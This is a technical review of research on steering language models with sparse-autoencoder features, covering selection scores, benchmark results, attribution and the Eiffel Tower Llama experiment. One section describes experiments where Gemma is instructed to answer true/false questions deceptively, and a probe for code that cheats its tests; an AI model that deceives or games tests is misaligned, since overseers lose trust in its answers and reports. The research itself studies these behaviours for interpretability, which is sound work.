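Steering with either feature eventually makes the text loop, so a high output score doesn't rule out degeneration. Only the "hair" feature, however, has a strength at which it works before the text collapses. The output score can't directly show whether such a strength exists, because it is computed from a single predicted token at one high strength. A feature for activism passed the 0.1 threshold with an output score of 0.142, but its published sample uses "movement" four times in one ungrammatical sentence.

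Arad and colleagues classify the sentence in the first example as showing no steering effect, although it mentions a teacher and teachers are obviously associated with primary schools. The mention may be a coincidence, but a measure based on 20 particular tokens would miss such an effect even if it were real.

### How much of the gain came from selection

The first test of the output score counted how often any of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. Without selection, they appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text. For features with output scores above 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4, while random subsets of the same size showed no gain. The test is partly circular because the output score uses the same 20 tokens, so it mainly shows that a change in one prediction carries over to longer text.

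The *AxBench* concepts provide a more independent test because a judge rates the text against a written label. Each concept is paired with one SAE feature, and Arad and colleagues dropped the pairs whose feature had an output score below a threshold. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B at the strictest threshold, 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
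| SAE in Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting in *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold relative to the published figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filtered score is 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. At layer 20, the score is 0.355 higher than the published figure. The unfiltered run already accounts for 0.102 of that increase, and the other 0.253 came with the filter. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase was already present in the unfiltered run.

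They suggest that the unfiltered scores are higher because of different instructions or an unstable judge, and both explanations are plausible. Their instructions came from three datasets, depending on whether the concept belonged to text, mathematics or code, and they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They also intervened differently, passing on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term.

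Arad and colleagues also change the order of averaging, without discussing it. *AxBench* takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five answers and then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose a feature produces two fluent answers, one full of the concept but unrelated to the instruction, the other on topic but without the concept. Each answer scores 0 under *AxBench*. If the ratings are averaged first, concept and instruction are 1, fluency is 2, and the score is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, so it could account for some of the difference between the two unfiltered figures. The table's results for ReFT-r1 and prompting come from the original test, so they aren't strictly comparable with the filtered SAE scores. At layer 31 the filtered SAE features lead ReFT-r1 by 0.069, much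 less than the 0.247 gained from the change of set-up.

The filtered average also covers fewer concepts than the prompting score of 1.075, which covers all 500. If the feature paired with a concept fails the threshold, the concept is dropped without a search for a better feature. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained. Since scores can't be negative, the total score of the remaining concepts can't exceed the total for all concepts. At layer 20, this means that at most 0.293 divided by 0.546, or 54 per cent, of the concepts remained, and the share may be far smaller.

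The result therefore supports only the claim that features with high output scores steer better than other features on the concepts they happen to represent. The experiment does not test whether the output score helps to choose between several candidate features for a given concept, which is the usual problem in practice.

### Change in token confidence

The output score is also higher for features tied to particular words. A feature for Portuguese might give each of 200 Portuguese words a 0.4 per cent probability of being the next token. Together they would have 80 per cent of the probability, so the model would almost certainly switch to Portuguese. But the output score uses only the likeliest of the feature's 20 tokens, so it would be about 0.004, far below the threshold of 0.1. The score for "hair" is 200 times as high, although both features would change the text completely.

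This bias may partly explain the pattern across layers. All the features in SAEScientist-Bench come from layers 9 and 20 of a 42-layer model, where output scores tend to be low, but some of them, including the best Portuguese features, had strong target effects. Nobody has published their output scores, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it is a good reason not to treat a low score in an early layer as proof that a feature can't steer.

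Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a measure without a word list. They steer a single feature after the opening "From my experience," and record how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes. With $p_{\max}$ for the probability of that token, the measure is

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{unsteered}}$$

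The general form averages over the $k$ most likely tokens, but the experiments use $k = 1$. $\Delta C$ is −1.39 if the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues look for features with a large change in either direction. The hypothetical Portuguese feature would qualify, since a fall from 0.2 to 0.004 gives +3.9.

However, the measure does not depend on the concept. A feature that puts nearly all the probability on a comma can score as high as one that puts it on "hair", and a feature that spreads the probability over random fragments can score as high as one for Portuguese. A large change shows that a feature affects the next token, but the effect may well be harmful.

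Even so, it did better than the output score in their experiments. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, tested 100 features from each, and scored the answers one at a time, as in the original benchmark:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

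The middle row gives some support to Arad and colleagues. Selecting features by output score multiplied the steering score by 1.7 to 1.8, close to the factor of 1.9 they found at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The selected features at that layer scored lower here, at 0.255 compared with 0.546 in their paper, but the two evaluations used different SAEs and concepts and averaged in a different order.

The last row probably overstates how well the new measure works. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed more than a dozen subsets, such as the one to five features with the largest rise or fall in confidence, ran the steering test on them and kept the best. The procedure therefore relies on the steering results it is meant to predict, and when the winning subset contains only a few features, luck can raise its score considerably. A fair test would choose the subset on one set of concepts and report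 its score on another. For the output score, they used a subset of the same size, which may not have been the best size for that score. The headline claim is a gain of 52.52 per cent over the output score, but the averages in the table give gains of 41, 37 and 13 per cent.

The same experiments compared steering with interpretability, which Wang and colleagues measure by having a language model describe a feature and then predict, from the description alone, which new texts will activate it. This is related to selectivity, but the comparison is between whole SAEs, using averages over 100 features. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, excluding ties. The correlation rose to 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which have about 50 active features per token, and was absent or slightly negative among the densest. An SAE's interpretability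 was almost uncorrelated (−0.07) with how much it gained from feature selection. Interpretability is therefore slightly useful for choosing an SAE to steer with, but knowing that an SAE is interpretable doesn't help with choosing a feature within it.

### Features matched to Stack Exchange tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen returned to selection by activation and got good steering from it. Instead of Neuronpedia's labels, they used the tags that people give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, from cooking to physics. A feature predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. To measure the match, they count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

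$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + w\,\text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

In the ordinary F1 score, the weight $w$ is 1. Here the researchers adjusted it for how common each tag is, as if every tag appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, $w$ is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten missed posts. This favours features that rarely fire without the tag, even if they miss many posts that have it. They then excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

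They tested these features on Gemma-2-9B-IT at layers 17 and 32, clamping each feature to a strength chosen for it. Layer 17 had not been used to tune the method. On several forums, the average score was about the same as the LoRA results in *AxBench* (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31), though prompting still did better.

Jørgensen and Hansen control for their set-up better than the other two replies do. They also steered in the same way with 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were roughly as low as in the original benchmark, so the judge, the clamping and the choice of strengths can't explain much of the improvement. They describe choosing a separate strength for each feature as a departure from *AxBench*, but the benchmark also chose a separate strength for each concept.

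The concepts did change. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher with them. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA scores come from the original concepts and from other layers. Easier concepts don't fully account for the higher scores, though. When the researchers restored the selected features' old Neuronpedia labels, the features still steered better than random ones, even when they hadn't used the output score to select them. Adding the output score brought only a modest further gain.

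So activation statistics helped here, whereas choosing by AUROC made no difference in *AxBench*. The most likely reason is that *AxBench* had to find a feature for every concept, however poorly the dictionary represented it, while Jørgensen and Hansen could search all pairs of features and tags and keep the closest matches. Their heavy penalty for false alarms may also have helped. Testing both selection rules on the same concepts would settle the question, but no experiment has yet done so.

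The published answers also show how uneven steering can be even when the average score is decent. With a feature for alcohol, Gemma translated "good evening" into French correctly but then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. With a feature for China, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing and scored 0. The automatic judge also made some errors. It gave 0 for the concept when a feature for ornithology led Gemma to describe Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches, and again when a feature for Spain led it to write a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some aspects of the answers more generously than the judge did. The scores may therefore be somewhat too low, but the trial was too small to show whether this affects some methods more than others.

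### The case against SAE steering and the case for it

The sceptics' first argument is that no SAE method has matched prompting on this benchmark. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals and works for any concept a person can describe. The improvements in SAE results since 2025 came partly from leaving out concepts for which the SAEs had no good feature. That is reasonable when studying what a dictionary contains, but a user who wants a model to write about a particular subject can't switch to one that the dictionary represents well.

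A second difficulty is that the results closest to LoRA depend on a large collection of tagged posts, while SAEs were attractive because they find directions without any labels. Anyone with labelled texts could use them to train a direction for the concept directly. ReFT-r1, which was trained this way on 144 examples per concept, scored 0.630 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B over all 500 concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B and couldn't steer it well, so the good results may not extend far beyond Gemma.

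The defenders' best argument is that an average over arbitrary features is a poor test of what the best ones can do. All three groups raised scores by selecting features, on Gemma and Qwen models and with several SAE designs. Selecting by output score takes only a short computation per feature and no labelled texts, yet it raised scores by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in most of the settings tested. Where labels are necessary, they are used only to identify existing features, and one labelled collection can identify features for many concepts at once.

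Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, since Gemma was trained to follow instructions. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products. They see its value in research, where a feature that brings its labelled concept into the output gives better evidence for the label than activations alone. This seems right, and it makes the missing degeneration rates more important. If the damage is supposed to be controlled, researchers need to report how often the text collapses, which an average harmonic mean doesn't show.

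The defenders have shown that SAE dictionaries contain features that steer much better than the first results suggested, and that measuring a feature's effect on the output helps to find them. They haven't shown that someone who starts with a concept can expect to find such a feature. For that person, the sceptics' finding that prompting steers better still holds, at least on the models tested so far.

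## Why activation statistics do not fix the effect of an intervention

Choosing features by AUROC made practically no difference to steering in *AxBench*. Other activation statistics are also used for steering, and *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) cites eight recent papers that build steering directions by comparing feature activations between sets of texts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen argue mathematically that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary text don't in general determine what an intervention will do, so no statistic computed from them alone can determine it either.

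### A perfect correlation with an unknown effect

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and ordinary text varies only the first. Three texts have hidden states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the model's later layers turn these into outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The output could equal $x_1$, but $x_1 + t\,x_2$ fits just as well for any number $t$, because $x_2$ is 0 in all three texts.

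Now suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The three points score 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 along it, and these scores correlate perfectly with the output. Steering with strength 1 moves every point 0.6 to the right and 0.8 up, off the axis, and changes the output by $0.6 + 0.8\,t$.

| Value of $t$ | Outputs on the three texts | Correlation with the feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
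| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | +4.6 |
| −2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −1.0 |

Nothing in the second and third columns helps to tell the rows apart, yet the effect differs in size and even in sign.

Proposition 1 in the paper extends the example to any number of dimensions. Let $V$ be the space of directions in which the observed hidden states differ from one another, which is the horizontal axis in the example. If the average push has any component outside $V$, we can add a linear term to the later layers' response that is zero on every observed text but gives the push any effect we choose. Adding this term does not change correlations, differences in means, probe weights or rank tests.

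AUROC belongs with the rank tests, since it is the Mann-Whitney statistic divided by the number of pairs. It is even further removed from the effect of steering than the proposition requires, because the concept labels come from the texts and the calculation doesn't use the model's output. Replacing every layer above the SAE would leave a feature's AUROC unchanged.

The proposition concerns only what the data can guarantee, so selective features can still steer well, as they did in the Portuguese task of SAEScientist-Bench. It also allows any linear change to the later layers, whereas training doesn't produce arbitrary layers and may well link what a feature detects to the effect of steering along its direction.

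The number of texts matters too. Guo, Li and Chen used groups of at most eleven prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions, while the hidden state at a single token has between 768 and 4,096. In the median case, more than 99.9 per cent of the steering vector's length lay outside $V$, but with so few prompts that would be true of almost any vector. Across millions of varied texts, the hidden states might differ in every direction, and the proposition would then not apply. Even then, a single summary such as a correlation could mislead, and strong steering could push the hidden state far outside the range that ordinary text produces.

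### Attribution and the probe-implied change

Anyone who can run the model can also compute its gradient, which supplies the information that the activations lack. Let $H$ be the hidden states of a prompt at all its tokens, strung together into one list, and let $F(H)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the list. If an intervention adds $\Delta(H)$ to the hidden states, its attribution is

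$$a(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts. For each prompt, one multiplies every change in the hidden states by the matching rate and adds up the results. This would be the exact effect if the output responded in a straight line. When the response is curved, it is only a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small enough pushes. A single backward pass through the model gives a prompt's gradient, and the same gradient then serves for every feature in the dictionary.

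The rival prediction uses only recorded data. A linear probe here is a straight-line fit of the output $Y$ to a feature's score $s$, where the score is how far the hidden state at the final token extends along the feature's direction. The slope of the line is

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s, Y)}{\operatorname{var}(s)}$$

The probe-implied change $\rho(\Delta)$ is this slope multiplied by the intervention's average change to the score. For example, if the output is 0.5 higher for each extra unit of score across prompts, an intervention that raises the score by 2 units on average has a probe-implied change of 1. Given the scales of the two variables, a correlation determines the same slope, as does a difference in means when the output has only two values. The result for the probe therefore also applies to these statistics.

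### The three terms of the gap

The difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - a = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}$$

**The Stein residual** comes from curvature, which makes the slope the probe measures between prompts differ from the gradient at each prompt. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that equals −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is its cube. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both. For a push of 1, the probe predicts a change of 1 and the attribution is 3, so the Stein residual is −2. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the hidden state or if the hidden states are jointly normal.

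**The omitted-variable term** comes from variables that change together across text but not under the intervention. In the paper's example, the hidden state is $H = (X, X)$, so its two numbers are equal in every prompt, as in (1, 1) or (2, 2). The output is the second number, but the probe uses only the first. Across prompts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first number does, so the probe predicts that steering along (1, 0) with strength 1 will raise the output by 1. But steering moves (2, 2) to (3, 2), so the output stays at 2 and the true effect is 0. Attribution correctly gives 0, the dot product of the gradient (0, 1) and the steering direction (1, 0).

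If the output had been the first number instead, the recorded data would have been identical and the probe would have been correct. In an SAE, the two numbers might correspond to two features that share a concept and usually activate together, or to the same information at two different tokens. Steering with one feature then leaves out whatever normally accompanies it.

**The edit-gradient covariance** arises when the intervention is larger on some prompts than on others. It is zero for steering with a fixed vector, but not for ablation, which removes however much of the feature is present. Suppose the hidden state is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, the output is $x^2/4$, and the intervention sets the state to 0. Where the state is 0, the change and the gradient are both 0. Where it is 2, the change is −2 and the gradient is 1. The attribution is the average of their products, 0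 and −2, which is −1. The probe multiplies its slope of 0.5 by the average change of −1 and predicts −0.5.

In this last example, the probe's prediction of the intervention's full effect is correct. Setting the state to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the others, an average of −0.5. The attribution is twice as large because it applies the slope at 2 to the whole change from 2 to 0. In the cube example, a push of 1 raises the output by 4 on average, so both predictions are wrong, though the attribution of 3 is much closer. The decomposition explains why the two predictions differ, but experiments are needed to show which is better in practice.

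### Tests on four models and eleven tasks

Guo, Li and Chen ran these experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks have short, definite answers and include naming a country's capital or language, giving an antonym, adding two numbers and working out which of two people received an object. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within the task. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test them.

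They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because the probe would otherwise have mostly measured differences between answers and lengths. When they pooled all the prompts of a task, these differences accounted for a median of 63 to 82 per cent of the slope.

The candidate features were chosen with FDFI, a statistical method that scores each feature's importance while allowing for its correlations with other features. The table compares attribution with the probe's slope for these candidates and shows how well each predicted the effect of ablating the features one at a time.

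| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Sign of ablation effect: gradient | Sign of ablation effect: probe | Mean error: gradient | Mean error: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

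The first column of results means that the probe typically overstated the effect of a small push by a factor of 20 to 35. Noisy slopes could create such a gap, so the researchers simulated what noise alone would produce. The simulated medians were between 6.7 and 22.6 per cent, depending on the model, and all 20,000 simulations for each model gave a larger share than the real data. The evidence is weaker for individual features, where the gap was statistically clear in 227 of 756 cases. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each similar in size to the slope.

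The probe's sign scores of 17 to 35 per cent count a prediction of no change as a wrong sign, so a score below 50 per cent doesn't mean that the probe usually got the direction wrong. It predicts no change when a feature is inactive on the final token, the only one it uses, and many features never fire there. In "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature might fire on "Turkey" but not on "speak". In 331 of the paper's 756 cases, both the probe's prediction and the attribution were large enough to have a meaningful sign, and they agreed in 217 of those, or about two thirds. Probes that averaged over all tokens almost never predicted no change, but they still overstated the attribution and often had the opposite sign.

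The gradient also had an advantage because it came from the prompt being tested, while the probe used one slope for a whole group. Replacing it with the average gradient of the other prompts in the group raised the mean error to between 0.032 and 0.115, still well below the probe's.

### The "Turkish" example

On one prompt, FDFI ranked a feature with little effect on the output above one with a larger effect. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. Ablating the feature it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Yet ablating the top-ranked feature changed the hidden states four times as much as ablating the other. The gradient predicted effects of 0.012 and 0.224 in standardised units,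 close to the measured effects of 0.015 and 0.201.

Guo, Li and Chen chose this case after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to have done better than FDFI, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The 23rd-ranked feature had a much smaller effect on other prompts, even within the same task. Ablating it raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462 and that of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629.

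A broader comparison tested sets of up to ten features on prompts that were not used to choose them. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation, probe slope or the Mann-Whitney test. The Mann-Whitney comparison is the paper's closest test of AUROC, but it separates prompts with high and low answer probabilities rather than texts with and without a concept. On Gemma-2-9B, the average effect was 2.17 standard deviations for the attribution sets and about 0.12 for the Mann-Whitney sets. Attribution's advantage over FDFI was less certain, with an interval that included zero.

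The comparison favoured attribution because it rewarded large effects, and the attribution sets were chosen to maximise predicted effects. As the paper acknowledges, a larger effect is not necessarily more useful. Predictions can also fail for sets of features even when they succeed for single features. On the Italian prompt, removing ten features chosen by attribution was predicted to raise the answer's log-probability by 0.316, but removing them lowered it by 0.066.

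### "Breakdown" does not mean collapsed text

The researchers first tested steering with very small pushes at the final token, on features selected for their large probe slopes. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and almost exactly the right size. But the median change in the answer's probability was less than 0.1 per cent, and a correctly computed gradient has to be accurate at that scale.

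The larger pushes, which are more informative, were one, two and five times each feature's highest activation on the test prompts. A case counted as a "breakdown" if the measured response per unit of push differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution. For the features selected by FDFI, breakdown occurred in 4 to 24 per cent of cases at one times the highest activation, depending on the model, and in 65 to 74 per cent at five times.

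This breakdown is a failure of the straight-line approximation. It is unrelated to repetitive or broken text, because the model wrote no text in these experiments. The researchers supplied the correct answer and recorded its probability.

Their measure of the response can miss damage. It is the difference between the outputs after a forward push and an equal backward push, divided by twice the size of the push. If a strong push in either direction lowers the answer's log-probability by 3, the difference is zero, and so is the measured response.

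Attribution also becomes less useful for choosing features as the pushes grow. When the push was one standard deviation of the feature's score, the feature that attribution ranked first had the largest measured response per unit of push in all 28 combinations of model and task. This fell to 16 combinations at one maximum activation and 5 at five times the maximum, barely above the 3.3 expected from random choice. Templeton and colleagues had to clamp features at three to ten times their maximum for their best-known examples. They intervened on every token of a different model, so the scales aren't strictly comparable, but attribution may well have lost most of its value for ranking features at the strengths people use.

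Attribution therefore predicts the target effect near zero strength, provided that $F$ measures the target concept. It does not directly predict degeneration. Two features that raise the probability of "rain" at the same initial rate have equal attributions, even if steering with one at a useful strength produces a weather forecast while steering with the other produces repetitive text.

### Features that align with a probe and features that drive the answer

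In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether the SAE features that detect a safety-relevant concept also drive the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A known probe direction in layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked SAE features by how closely their decoder directions align with this probe direction, and separately by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with each feature's activation. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

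They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from probe alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as ablating those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much of the hidden state, so a weaker intervention can't explain why fewer answers flipped. The learned set, in the top row of the table, had the largest effect on both the probe's output and the model's behaviour. This contradicts Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that the two move in opposite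 ways. They found this set by looking for features whose alignment multiplied by their activation reproduces the probe's output. The results better support their narrower conclusion that alignment is a poor guide when it ignores how strongly a feature fires.

The weak result for the steepest gradients is only weak evidence against attribution, because the attribution of an ablation multiplies the gradient by the activation that the ablation removes. Tiwari and colleagues averaged the size of the gradient alone, so a feature could rank near the top while being inactive on nearly every prompt. They also ignored the gradient's sign, so a set could contain features with opposite effects. Ranking by the full product would have been a better test, but they didn't run it.

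The flips also went mostly in one direction. In one run with 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the intervention made the model more inclined to answer "False" rather than more honest. Coherence was reported as 100 per cent throughout, but any valid "True" or "False" counted as coherent, so this measure cannot show whether steering degrades longer text.

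An attempt to repeat the analysis on Qwen3-8B, with a probe for code that cheats its tests, failed because the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26 per cent of the probe's signal. The rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating the 50 features that best explained the probe changed 32.7 per cent of its predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1 per cent on the original hidden states. No method of choosing features could have done much better, because the SAE's features didn't capture most of the signal.

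### Random controls that are equally active

The random control in the "True" or "False" experiment is weak because it matches the other sets only in number of features. Most of a dictionary's 16,384 features are inactive on a given prompt, so ablating 16 at random will often change nothing. The control's flip rate of 0.8 per cent may be due more to this inactivity than to how unusual the other sets are.

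In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison. They studied four tasks that Gemma-2-2B can solve from examples in the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word sequence and copying the word that followed it. In each of three SAEs, they selected the features that were active at the final token on at least 90 per cent of a task's prompts and were consistently active across different versions of the task. This left 4 to 78 features per task. They ablated all the features in each set at once and compared the effect with that of ablating each of 20 random sets of the same size, made up of features with similar activation frequency and strength.

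| Task and SAE type | Features ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Accuracy with matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Word copying, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labelling by trigger words, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying made-up rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

The model had answered every test prompt correctly before the ablation, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Ablating the selected features lowered it by 4.3 to 82.1 points, and the drop was larger than for the matched sets in all twelve combinations of task and SAE. The match can't have been perfect, because the selected set included every feature that met the selection threshold, so the random features must have been somewhat less consistent. That seems unlikely to explain a difference of 75 points.

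This result is a partial counterexample to the pessimism about activation statistics, since the researchers found important features by looking only at when they fire. It is consistent with Proposition 1, which rules out only a guarantee of success. It isn't evidence for AUROC, because the researchers selected features that are nearly always active during a task without checking whether they are inactive elsewhere, so the selected features could have been quite unselective.

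The features that matter for a task may also be poor choices for steering. Hoang and colleagues ablated single features on many prompts and compared the changes in the model's output scores. The changes rarely pointed in a consistent direction across prompts. Copying and rule-following features had mostly diffuse effects, probably because the right answer is a different word each time. Features for facts about countries had more orderly effects, but these usually still varied along several directions.

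A feature's attribution depends on the output chosen. A copying feature can have a large attribution for "the correct answer", whatever word that is, and almost none for any particular word. Someone who wants to steer a model towards a concept needs the attribution for that concept, because a feature's importance to a task doesn't show that steering with it will make the model write about a particular subject.

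## How steering strength turns an effect into repetition in the Eiffel Tower Llama

Attribution describes a feature's effect near zero strength, but people steer at strengths large enough to change whole paragraphs. Finding out what happens in between requires steering with one feature at many strengths and scoring the text each time. Louapre (2025), at Hugging Face, did this in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*. He wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the Golden Gate Bridge.

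### One feature and six measurements

The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. Louapre searched Neuronpedia for Eiffel Tower features and found only one clear match in layer 15, feature 21576, which is active on 0.007 per cent of tokens. Its strongest activations, up to 4.77, fall on the end of "Eiffel", which is split into the three tokens "E", "iff" and "el".

The ten tokens that the feature's direction promotes most include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and none names the tower or Paris. Filtering by Arad and colleagues' output score would therefore probably have excluded this feature, even though it does steer the model.

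As in *AxBench*, a language model (here OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS) rated each answer from 0 to 2 for concept inclusion, instruction following and fluency. Louapre added three cheaper measures:

- **Repetition** is the share of an answer's three-word sequences that are repeats. In short answers, values above 0.2 usually mean a visible problem.
- **Surprise** is the average negative log-probability per token that the unsteered model gives to the answer.
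- **Explicit mention** records whether the word "eiffel" appears.

Louapre took his prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 everyday instructions, and used half for tuning and half for the final test. He scaled the feature's direction to length 1, so a strength of 8 adds a vector of length 8. On the opening lines of *Moby Dick*, the average length of the model's hidden states was roughly equal to the layer number, or about 15 at layer 15. He therefore searched strengths from 0 to about 15, using 50 prompts and answers of up to 256 tokens.

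### From no effect to "E E E E E"

| Strength | Concept inclusion | Instruction following | Fluency | Typical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 0 | close to 2 | close to 2 | Ordinary answers |
| 8.5 | about 0.75 | about 1.5 | about 1.0 | Some mentions of the tower, some repetition |
| Well above 10 | falling | near 0 | near 0 | "E E E E E" |

Most of the change happens abruptly, between strengths of 7 and 9, which is about half the typical length of the hidden state. Over this range, concept inclusion rises while fluency and instruction following fall. At higher strengths, concept inclusion falls too, because the model no longer gets as far as naming the tower. The harmonic mean of the three ratings was highest at 8.5, though Louapre warns that the curve is very noisy even with 50 prompts per point.

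He then tested that strength on the 400 prompts he had set aside, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Concept inclusion averaged 1.03, instruction following 1.35 and fluency 0.78, and the repetition measure was 0.27. The harmonic mean averaged 0.44. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response averaged 1.67 on the same measure, with a fluency of 1.55.

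Nonzero scores start at 1, so at least 56 per cent of the steered answers must have got a 0 for something, which the average ratings don't show. Averaged in the order that Arad and colleagues used, the same data would give about 1.0. Louapre says steering fails with a zero rating on about 20 per cent of prompts. That figure can't refer to this version, but it may describe one of his later, improved ones.

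Part of the problem is that some prompts need stronger steering than others. In the first trials on Neuronpedia, a strength of 8 made the model answer "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and a strength of 11 produced gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 brought in the Eiffel Tower, so neither strength worked for both prompts. Choosing the strength separately for each prompt may therefore work better than the narrow range in the averages suggests.

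### Clamping, decoding and extra features

Clamping the feature to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 raised concept inclusion without harming the other ratings. *AxBench* had found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma models. Louapre suggests the difference may come from the model or the concept, but he can't determine the cause from one feature on one model.

Louapre offers two explanations for the gain from clamping. The first is that adding can push an already active feature too high, which clamping prevents. But preventing this should mainly have improved fluency, and the improvement was in concept inclusion. The second is that later parts of the model activate "suppressor" features that counteract the steering, as when the model writes that it is the tower and then retracts this. Louapre has not tested this explanation, and it isn't obvious why clamping would overcome suppression in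 later layers. His article gives code for adding but no formula for clamping, which makes the result harder to interpret. If he measured the activation with the SAE's encoder, adding and clamping would differ on very few tokens of ordinary text.

Louapre also reduced repetition by changing how the model picks its tokens. He lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. Fluency rose, and concept inclusion did not fall. He changed both settings at once, so the separate effect of each is unknown. *AxBench* did not use a repetition penalty, on the grounds that ordinary users don't use one.

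Finally, he steered with several Eiffel Tower features together. He had found 19 across seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11 to 23. He then searched automatically for the best combination of strengths, first for two features and then for all eight. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, concept inclusion fell slightly, and the harmonic mean was only marginally higher than with one feature.

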